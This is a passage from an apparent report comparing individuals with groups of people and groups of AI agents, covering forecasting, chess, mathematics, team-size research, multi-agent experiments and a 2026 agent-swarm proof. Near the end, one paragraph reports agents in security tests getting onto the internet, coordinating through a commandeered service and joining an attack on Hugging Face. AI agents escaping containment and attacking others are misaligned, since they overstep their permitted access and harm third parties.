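The Good Judgment Project provides stronger evidence, because it randomly assigned people to work alone or together and scored their forecasts of real events. It competed in a tournament that began in 2011, sponsored by a research agency of the American intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, when volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date.

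The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, and the worst possible forecast scores 2. These are the average scores in the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
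| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training in probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, with training in probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Teams of "superforecasters" | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The scores are for individual forecasts, so averaging doesn't explain the teams' advantage. Team members shared news articles, explained their reasoning and criticised one another's, and their individual forecasts improved. Part of the improvement may have come from extra lessons, given only to teams, on how to criticise usefully and demand good evidence.

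The superforecasters were the 60 best performers of the first year, in five teams of 12. They beat ordinary teams by more than ordinary teams beat people working alone. Mellers and colleagues think that working together helped the superforecasters improve, but the project had no group of equally good forecasters who worked alone, so it can't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of choosing the best people. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that forecasting skill was consistent over time, and that intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted it.

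The Good Judgment Project's official forecasts combined those of thousands of volunteers, giving more weight to the best forecasters. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, these forecasts beat a simple average of ordinary forecasters by more than 60%. But individual superforecasters did almost as well, and one beat the combined forecast in the second year. Teams of ordinary forecasters beat the simple average by only about 10%. Choosing better forecasters therefore seems to have improved accuracy more than adding forecasters did. An AI company could run many copies of its best forecaster, but their shared mistakes would limit the benefit of averaging.

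### Kasparov against the world

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game on a Microsoft website against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day to vote on each move, and the move with the most votes was played. Four young players posted recommendations, and thousands of people discussed them on a forum. One of the four, the 15-year-old American Irina Krush, collected the best ideas into a shared analysis, and for about 40 moves in a row the crowd chose the move she recommended.

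Kasparov won after 62 moves over four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Three years earlier, his rival Anatoly Karpov had needed only 32 moves to beat an online crowd that had much less chance to confer. So organisation seems to have helped a lot, although two games against different opponents can't prove it.

The crowd included grandmasters, who contributed analysis, and many participants used chess programs. Kasparov admitted to reading the crowd's forum, which gave him an advantage an ordinary opponent wouldn't have had. Still, tens of thousands of people failed to outplay one exceptional person, even though a group can examine different lines of play at the same time. Someone had to compare those lines and choose a plan, and much of that work fell to Krush.

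### Mathematics by crowd

The mathematician Timothy Gowers started the Polymath Project in 2009 by inviting readers of his blog to help find a new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably solved the main problem. The participants included Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields Medalists, so this too was a group of experts rather than ordinary people.

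A later project shows more clearly what a group can add. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath group reduced this number to 4,680 by improving separate parts of the proof. Then James Maynard, also working alone, found a different method that brought it down to 600, and the group used Maynard's method to reach 246. Individuals supplied both of the new methods, and the group was very good at improving them. (Tao found much the same method as Maynard independently.)

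One project, on the Erdős discrepancy problem (a question about patterns in sequences of +1 and −1), stalled after making partial progress. Tao solved the problem in 2015, using a simplification that the group had found. Even a failed collaboration can leave work that helps an individual later, if someone writes it down.

### Factored cognition

The people in these projects could read the whole discussion. Factored cognition is stricter, because people solve a problem in short pieces and each sees only their own part. The research organisation Ought studied it because AI systems might one day work this way. It is also a good test for copies with limited memories, which might never see a whole project at once.

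Some tasks suit this method perfectly. In the earlier example of multiplying two 20-digit numbers, the 400 small multiplications could go to 400 strangers. Writing is harder to divide, but in 2011 Aniket Kittur and colleagues tried it with an online system, CrowdForge. One worker outlined an encyclopedia article, others collected facts for each heading, and others turned them into paragraphs. Each article took about 36 small jobs and cost about $3. Readers rated these articles higher than those written by individuals for similar pay, and about as high as articles in the Simple English Wikipedia. But this was a fairly easy case, because the sections of a short encyclopedia article hardly depend on one another.

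In an experiment published in 2020, Ought tested whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. The arguments supported true or false claims about film reviews, and each participant saw a single step without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some false claims by spotting implausible steps. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

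Mathematicians have a better way of checking steps, which is to use a computer. In 2023 Tao and about two dozen volunteers took three weeks to translate a new proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Experts who understood the full proof divided it into small statements. A volunteer could then prove one statement without understanding the rest, because the computer checked that it fitted with the others. But the full proof already existed, and nobody has shown that people who each see only a small part can make a major discovery.

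### Lost effort and late software

In the 1880s the French engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard men pulled on a rope, alone and together. In his published figures, two men pulled 1.86 times as hard as one, four pulled 3.08 times as hard, and seven pulled 3.92 times as hard, the same as eight.

Groups can lose output because people get in each other's way or because they try less hard. In 1979 Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins separated the two effects by asking students to shout as loudly as they could. In real groups of six, each person produced 36% as much sound as when alone. Students who wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them produced 74%. The drop to 74% was therefore due to reduced effort, and the further drop to 36% was due to poor timing and interfering sounds.

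Psychologists call reduced effort in groups social loafing. In 1993 Karau and Williams reviewed 78 studies and found that it was common, but shrank or disappeared when others could see each person's contribution or when the task mattered to the people doing it. *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity* (2019) similarly links lost productivity to people who see no value in contributing or think their contribution makes no difference.

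Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Existing staff have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more people to coordinate with.

Suppose ten programmers have two months of work left, or 20 person-months, and their manager hires five more. If each newcomer needs a month of full-time training from an experienced programmer, only five people do useful work in the first month. The remaining 15 person-months then take all 15 programmers another month. The project finishes no earlier than it would have without the new hires, and any extra coordination makes it later. Brooks admitted that his law was a gross oversimplification, and it is based on experience rather than experiments. It applies mainly to projects that are nearly finished, since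 on a longer project the newcomers would be able to make up for the time spent training them.

Brooks also thought that a program's basic design should come from one mind, or a very few, so that its parts fit together. He proposed teams in which one chief programmer made the important decisions and the others provided support. This resembles how Krush worked with the crowd.

### Research teams and harder ideas

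Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) compared small and large teams across more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They measured disruption, or how far a work replaced earlier ones in later citations:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only its references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. A value of 1 means later works all cited the paper but none of its references, and −1 means they all cited both.

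Small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. The average paper from a team of 50 ranked 70 percentiles lower in disruption than the average paper by a single author. This fits the history of the prime-number problem, but it is weak evidence that adding people to a team makes it less original, because well-understood problems may attract large teams. Alexander Petersen and colleagues have also argued that the length of reference lists biases the disruption measure, and that correcting for this changes the measure's relation to team size.

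Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) asked how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They start from a simple identity:

rate of improvement = research productivity × number of researchers

The rate stayed at about 35% a year from the early 1970s to 2014, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold. Productivity per researcher therefore fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level, or by about 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

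They conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. Some of the fall could instead come from the parallel penalty. If doubling the number of researchers raises progress by only 41%, as in the earlier example, then 18 times as many researchers make only about 4.2 times (√18) as much progress. Ideas would then have become about 4 times harder to find, rather than 18 times. The chip data alone can't show which explanation matters more.

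### Which tasks divide well

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted tasks by how a group combines its members' work. *Kill Chaos with Kindness* (2022) gives examples of three of his categories. In an additive task, such as tug of war, the result is the total of everyone's work. In a disjunctive task, such as proving a theorem, it is the result of the best member. In a conjunctive task, such as running an assembly line, it is the result of the worst. The evidence above suggests adding two more kinds:

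| Kind of task | What determines the result | Effect of adding people |
|---|---|---|
| Separable parts, such as preparing tax returns | Everyone's total output | Output grows almost in proportion |
| Search with a checkable answer, such as anagrams | The best attempt | Large at first, then little |
| Averaging, such as forecasting | How far errors cancel out | Large at first, then limited by shared errors |
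| A chain of steps, such as an assembly line | The weakest step | Harmful unless someone checks the work |
| A connected whole, such as the design of a program | How well one mind understands all the parts | Small, and sometimes harmful |

Adding people to a search makes it more likely to succeed, because any one of them might find the answer, but adding people to a chain of work in which any mistake ruins the job makes it more likely to fail.

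Connected tasks are the hardest to study because experiments are usually short. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021), people assigned students to rooms under rules about who could live near whom. Groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex versions, but not on simple ones. *Better together* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of task with 85 people and found that groups did better on simple versions and worse on complex ones.

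The two results conflict less than they seem to. According to the Computational Social Science Lab's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform*, the groups in the 2021 experiment also found worse solutions as the task became more complex, but their greater speed more than made up for it. Nederhand and colleagues scored the quality of the solutions, and had only about seven groups of three at each level of difficulty. Together, the experiments suggest that groups can finish a connected task faster but may produce worse solutions.

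Problems at the far end may need one person's insight. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded. Nobody can test this, but the work of Zhang and Maynard makes it plausible. A task can change category, though. Once someone understands a connected problem well enough to divide it, as with the proof in Lean, much of the remaining work becomes separable.

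### Which losses copied AIs could avoid

Some of the losses in human groups come from human limits, such as slow speech, rather than from the task. In an hour-long meeting of ten people, each can speak for six minutes on average, or about 900 words. An AI that writes 60 words a second could write as much in 15 seconds, and other AIs could read it almost immediately. More communication doesn't always help, however. If a group had no way to check which of two advertisements was better, discussing them faster wouldn't settle the question.

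Copies would also save most of the time people spend on training. In the example of the late software project, five trained copies could start at once, and 15 workers would finish the 20 person-months of work in about 40 days instead of two months. The copies could learn about the project by copying the memory of a worker already on it.

Social loafing and office politics come from people's own interests, such as saving effort or winning promotion. Copies of an AI system with the same goal might avoid both. But copies can also have different goals. An owner could reward each copy for its own results, which would give it a reason to compete with the others.

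Other losses come from the structure of the task, because some steps still can't start until others finish, and parts that depend on each other still have to fit together. Copies could reduce these losses by working as a few fast workers instead of many slow ones, since each worker could then understand more of the whole task. Copying doesn't make new ideas easier to find, so if chip research keeps getting harder, artificial researchers will also need to grow in number or ability.

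Copies may do worse than groups of people because they are alike. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) found that pairs of people classifying images did no better overall than individuals. On the hardest task, identifying species, pairs with mixed training improved more than pairs in which both people had only general training. Identical copies would lack this variety unless their owner trained them differently.

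As with the parallel penalty, the human organisation that the copies have to beat also suffers from the structural losses, so the copies could beat it without being well coordinated in absolute terms. The human evidence is weakest for very large numbers of copies, because most experiments involve fewer than ten people at a time, and even the crowd that played Kasparov relied on a few organisers.

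## Evidence from groups of AI agents

Researchers have also studied groups of AI agents, which are a more direct guide than groups of people to how copies of an AI system would work together. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to the results.

Five agents that use five times as much computing as one agent may do better for that reason alone. The strictest experiments therefore give a single agent as much computing as the whole group.

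### One agent against several at equal cost

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and group structure, with roughly equal computing for single agents and groups. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four ways of organising a group:

- In an independent group, the agents work alone and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
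- In a centralised group, a coordinator divides up the task, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised group, all the agents discuss the task in rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid group has a coordinator, but the other agents can also talk to each other.

The results depended heavily on the task. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate, so a gain of 81% in financial analysis means a rise from 35% to 63%:

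| Task | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
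| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Across all tasks and structures, groups did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

Financial analysis divides well among agents because one can read the news about a company while another reads its official filings and a third looks at its operations. The coordinator then combines what they find. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, are short chains of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing.

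Communication between agents also used up the reasoning budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralised group 28 and a hybrid group 44. With an average budget of 4,800 tokens (about 3,600 words), the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn, the centralised group 170 and the hybrid group 110.

Adding agents helped less when a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45%. This rule held in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tasks. But the study covers only six kinds of task, and the statistical evidence for the pattern is weaker when the analysis accounts for this small number. A single agent also scored almost the same on financial analysis as on the command-line tasks, yet adding agents had very different effects on the two, so how well a task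 can be divided probably matters more than how hard it is.

These comparisons are stricter than the lower bound requires. The lower bound assumes an owner who can pay for many copies, so the copies only have to get more done in the same time, even if inefficiently. The owner could also avoid the losses on planning by giving the whole task to one agent and leaving the others idle, but a project made up entirely of such tasks would go no faster with 10,000 agents than with one.

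### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues also used the agents' transcripts to estimate how much extra work mistakes caused as they spread through a group. This measure was 17.2 times the single-agent level in independent groups, 7.8 times in decentralised groups, 5.1 times in hybrid groups and 4.4 times in centralised groups.

Independent groups failed 63% of their tasks, centralised groups 54%, and single agents 53%. Independent groups therefore failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, so the figure of 17.2 doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

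The structures differ mainly in whether anyone checks the work. In an independent group, one agent's mistake goes straight into the final answer. In the other three kinds, a coordinator or other agents could object, and factual errors were on average 23% less common than with a single agent. In financial analysis, where numbers are easy to compare, they were 31% less common. More connections between agents also created new errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% in centralised groups and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

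### Later comparisons

The strongest models in that study date from 2025, and no group had more than nine agents. Later experiments have mostly found the same weakness on reasoning problems. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested three families of models on questions that require linking several facts, and found that single agents did at least as well as groups with the same amount of thinking. The paper's explanation is that a single agent keeps all its reasoning in one place, while agents in a group have to pass messages to each other. By a theorem from information theory, passing on or rewording a message can lose information about the original question but can't add any.

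Debate between agents has also done poorly. *PACE* (2026) reviews several comparisons with equal resources. In one, with 23 models and 5,500 runs, debate often did no better than asking a model several times and taking the most common answer. In another, agents that had to reach a consensus used two to three times as many tokens as an agent that corrected its own work, and were no more accurate.

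Groups of AI agents may have a best size. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that adding copies of one model improves performance up to a point and then reduces it, especially on reasoning tasks. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building software each used the fewest tokens when they worked in groups of about eight, though using fewer tokens per agent doesn't necessarily produce better software.

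*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to predict whether adding agents will help. A small trial run measures how similar the agents' answers are and how often they are wrong together, which gives a number, β. If β is near zero, there is a fixed limit to how much independent evidence the group can provide, like the limit of ten judges in the earlier example of correlated errors. If β is clearly above zero, each new agent still adds some independent evidence. Kim and colleagues had little success with mixing different models, an obvious way to get more variety. On web searches, centralised groups of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower than groups using only the stronger model.

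An equal token budget can also mean different things. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Counting everything the agents read would therefore mostly penalise a group for giving each member the same instructions. Counting only what they write leaves out the tokens they use to read each other's messages. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message twice, once when an agent writes it and once when another reads it. If eight agents each send a coordinator a 1,000-token report, the reports use 16,000 tokens, which a single agent could have used for thinking.

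Long tasks may favour groups more than these experiments suggest. Ord points out that most of the experiments stop before a model fills its context window, which holds a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that, a single agent has to continue from a compressed summary of its work. Ord guesses that further thinking would then help the agent less, and that a large group might become competitive. But ten agents that have each written 900,000 tokens can't read all of one another's work either, so they too would depend on summaries.

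Genewein and colleagues cite work by Ord, Qi and colleagues, and Tomašev and colleagues on how extra agents save time but use more tokens. They consider it an open question which problems groups are good at, and whether agents work best under central control or in something like a market, where prices determine which agent does what.

### Training agents to work together

Developers have mostly trained models to work alone, which may explain part of the poor results. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work in organisations. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists. They post messages on a shared board, exchange files and can read each other's full reasoning. All copies receive the same reward for the overall result, and a time limit gives them a reason to work in parallel.

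After training, an organisation of nine copies of a model scored 39.0% on a test of advanced olympiad proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single copy. Organisations did better than a single copy on 12 of 16 tests, with an average gain of 3.6 points. The gains were largest on office work that divides easily, and coding did not improve. Two models without this training mostly did worse in the same kind of organisation than they did alone, which suggests that coordination is partly a skill that models can learn.

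Most of the gain came from extra thinking. A single copy that could write as much as the whole organisation achieved about four fifths of the improvement. Choosing the best of eight separate attempts worked about as well as the organisation. The organisation's main advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculated that it needed about a third of the single copy's time and just over half the time of the separate attempts.

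The organisations also changed during training, in ways familiar from human companies. In software projects, the share of hires who led other agents rose from about 1% to 11%, and the share of projects in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. At first most plans gave each agent one component to build, but later plans more often had separate stages for building, testing and reviewing. On a set of long tasks, organisations fell behind the single agent while they hired and planned. Those with two or four specialists overtook it after about 24 minutes and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12 hours.

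### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI used a group about a thousand times as large. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and within a finite time the speed in one place grows without limit. Whether this could happen was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each.

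On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that others had solved two of these problems. It then set agents running a new, unreleased model to work on all the open ones, in these steps:

1. OpenAI divided the agents into groups of different sizes. They could send messages within their own group, read a stored copy of the internet and run code.
2. It gave different groups different versions of the problem. Two versions ask for a proof that a fluid with no outside force always flows smoothly, and two ask for a proof that the flow can break down under a force.
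3. It also set some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that these can break down even without an outside force.
4. That result made Navier–Stokes look the most promising of the big problems. OpenAI moved agents to it from the others and showed them the Euler solution. When further training produced a better version of the model, the agents switched to it.
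5. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and included them in new instructions. The group that found the proof had this help.

The proof was ready on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into the Lean language and check it.

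### Three messages an hour

OpenAI reports that the work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion tokens of output and 2.7 million messages. Dividing by 10,000 agents gives:

130 billion ÷ 10,000 = 13 million tokens per agent

2.7 million ÷ 10,000 = 270 messages per agent

Over 88 hours, that is about 41 tokens a second and three messages an hour. The average agent wrote 48,000 tokens, or around 36,000 words, for every message it sent. If a message had 1,000 tokens, which is probably an overestimate, messages made up only 2% of the tokens written.

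A group of 10,000 agents contains about 50 million pairs. If each message went to one agent, at most one pair in 18 communicated directly. Kim and colleagues had warned that communication might overwhelm large groups, because the total number of turns in their experiments grew faster than the number of agents. OpenAI's agents seem to have avoided this problem by communicating rarely.

These averages are rough. Many agents joined from other problems partway through, so they must have worked faster than 41 tokens a second while they were active. The totals may include groups that didn't find the proof. Each message counts only once, even if thousands of agents read it, and OpenAI doesn't say how many agents read each one or whether they also shared files.

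Even so, the agents apparently did most of their thinking alone. The messages could still have mattered, since a single one with the right idea could save thousands of agents from a dead end. Much of the coordination also came from outside the groups. OpenAI chose the problems, moved the agents and pooled their results, much as Irina Krush collected the best ideas of the crowd that played Kasparov.

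Agents can also organise themselves, sometimes when nobody wants them to. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents in OpenAI's security tests got onto the internet and turned an online service into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it over six days, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

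### Could fewer agents have found the proof?

OpenAI didn't report a run with one agent, or with a small group, that used the same number of tokens, so nobody knows how much the group's size contributed. A single agent writing 41 tokens a second would need about 100 years to produce 130 billion. A more practical test would be to run 1,000 agents for five weeks. If they also succeeded, the larger group's only advantage would have been saving time, which was also most of the advantage of the organisations that Zarov and colleagues trained.

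The quality of the model may have mattered more than the number of copies. OpenAI had been training the model only since 28 August and calls it much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The model also improved during the run.

The agents also started from human ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the basic strategy, which builds a breakdown out of infinitely many well-behaved layers. By 2023 they had used it on a version of the Euler equations, but only with an irregular force. The agents' main contribution was to make it work with a smooth one. The rumour may have helped as well, because it suggested that such problems were within reach. (It was partly wrong, since nobody else had solved Navier–Stokes.)

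Finding a proof is also a nearly ideal task for a large group. If 10,000 agents try different ideas, only one has to succeed, and a computer can check its proof within hours. In the experiments with people, groups did best on this kind of task.

The effort was small compared with that in the test for ASI, where the experts have 300,000 person-years. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, which is 440 person-years at 2,000 hours a year if they worked at human speed. The agents were probably much faster than people at some of the work, but even at 50 times human speed they would have done 22,000 person-years of work.

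It was also cheap for its size. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The share for Navier–Stokes would be $6.5 million, or about $7.40 per agent per hour, which is less than half the price of the coding agent in the earlier cost estimate.

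### Results from smaller groups

Other mathematical results of 2026 needed far fewer agents:

| Result | Who found it | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breaks down under a smooth force | About 10,000 agents | 88 hours, 130 billion tokens |
| Euler breaks down without a force | Nearly 100 agents | About 50 hours |
| Euler breaks down under a smooth force | Two mathematicians with Claude and Codex | Almost a year |
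| More than 66% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line | Claude, with about 60 copies | 31 million tokens |

The Euler proof without a force took about 5,000 agent-hours, 1/176 of what Navier–Stokes took. One agent could have worked that many hours in seven months.

The two mathematicians were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster said progress had been slow for most of the year. They then had a breakthrough in mid-August and a computer-checked proof a week later. They mainly used publicly available models, so comparing their year with OpenAI's 88 hours isn't a fair test of a small group against a large one. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told reporters that the agents had solved Euler by a completely different method. But according to Scientific American, the agents' Navier–Stokes proof used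 a method similar to the two mathematicians'. If that is right, a very large group and a very small one arrived at much the same idea.

The zeta function result is the strongest evidence that huge groups aren't always necessary. Before it, the best proven share of the function's zeros on the critical line was about 42%. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude proved the weaker zeta function result instead. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Claude wrote about 31 million tokens, less than 1/4,000 of the Navier–Stokes total. At 41 tokens a second, one agent could have written that many in nine days.

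These problems differ too much in difficulty for a fair comparison, and companies are more likely to publicise successful runs. But as noted earlier, 20 independent agents achieved most of the gain that about 100 agents did, which supports the same conclusion.

### Work without a clear test of success

Companies and governments mostly do work that no computer can mark as right or wrong. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents work closer to this kind. They assigned the agents a topic or a whole field of science, told them to make useful progress and supplied no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas, including optimisation and thermodynamics, and had proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth.

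Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of the work they had checked. But they estimated that a full review would take them months, and they didn't know how much of the work was new. Most of it seemed to be small advances like those that make up an ordinary scientist's output. They didn't compare the groups with single agents, so the experiment shows that such groups can do research, but not that working as a group helped.

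The agents had made checking the slowest part of the work. Suppose a result takes a scientist ten days to produce and two to check. If agents produce it instantly and the scientist still checks it, the work goes only six times as fast, however many agents there are. This is Amdahl's law, with checking as the serial step. The problem was milder in a survey of 637 scientists, where 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

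Agents could take over the reviewing too. That would remove the delay, but copies of one model might still approve each other's mistakes. The training of *Avalon-M1* shows that agents can learn to review each other more often, but the model learned from tasks with a score, so it's unclear from this training whether their reviews would catch a bad strategy.

The evidence also covers only short periods. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents ran for weeks, and capable agents are too new for anyone to have watched a large group pursue one goal for years. In drug development, a team may choose the wrong biological target in the first year and learn of it only years later, when the trials fail. A group of agents that shared a mistaken belief about the target could work efficiently until then and still develop the wrong drug.
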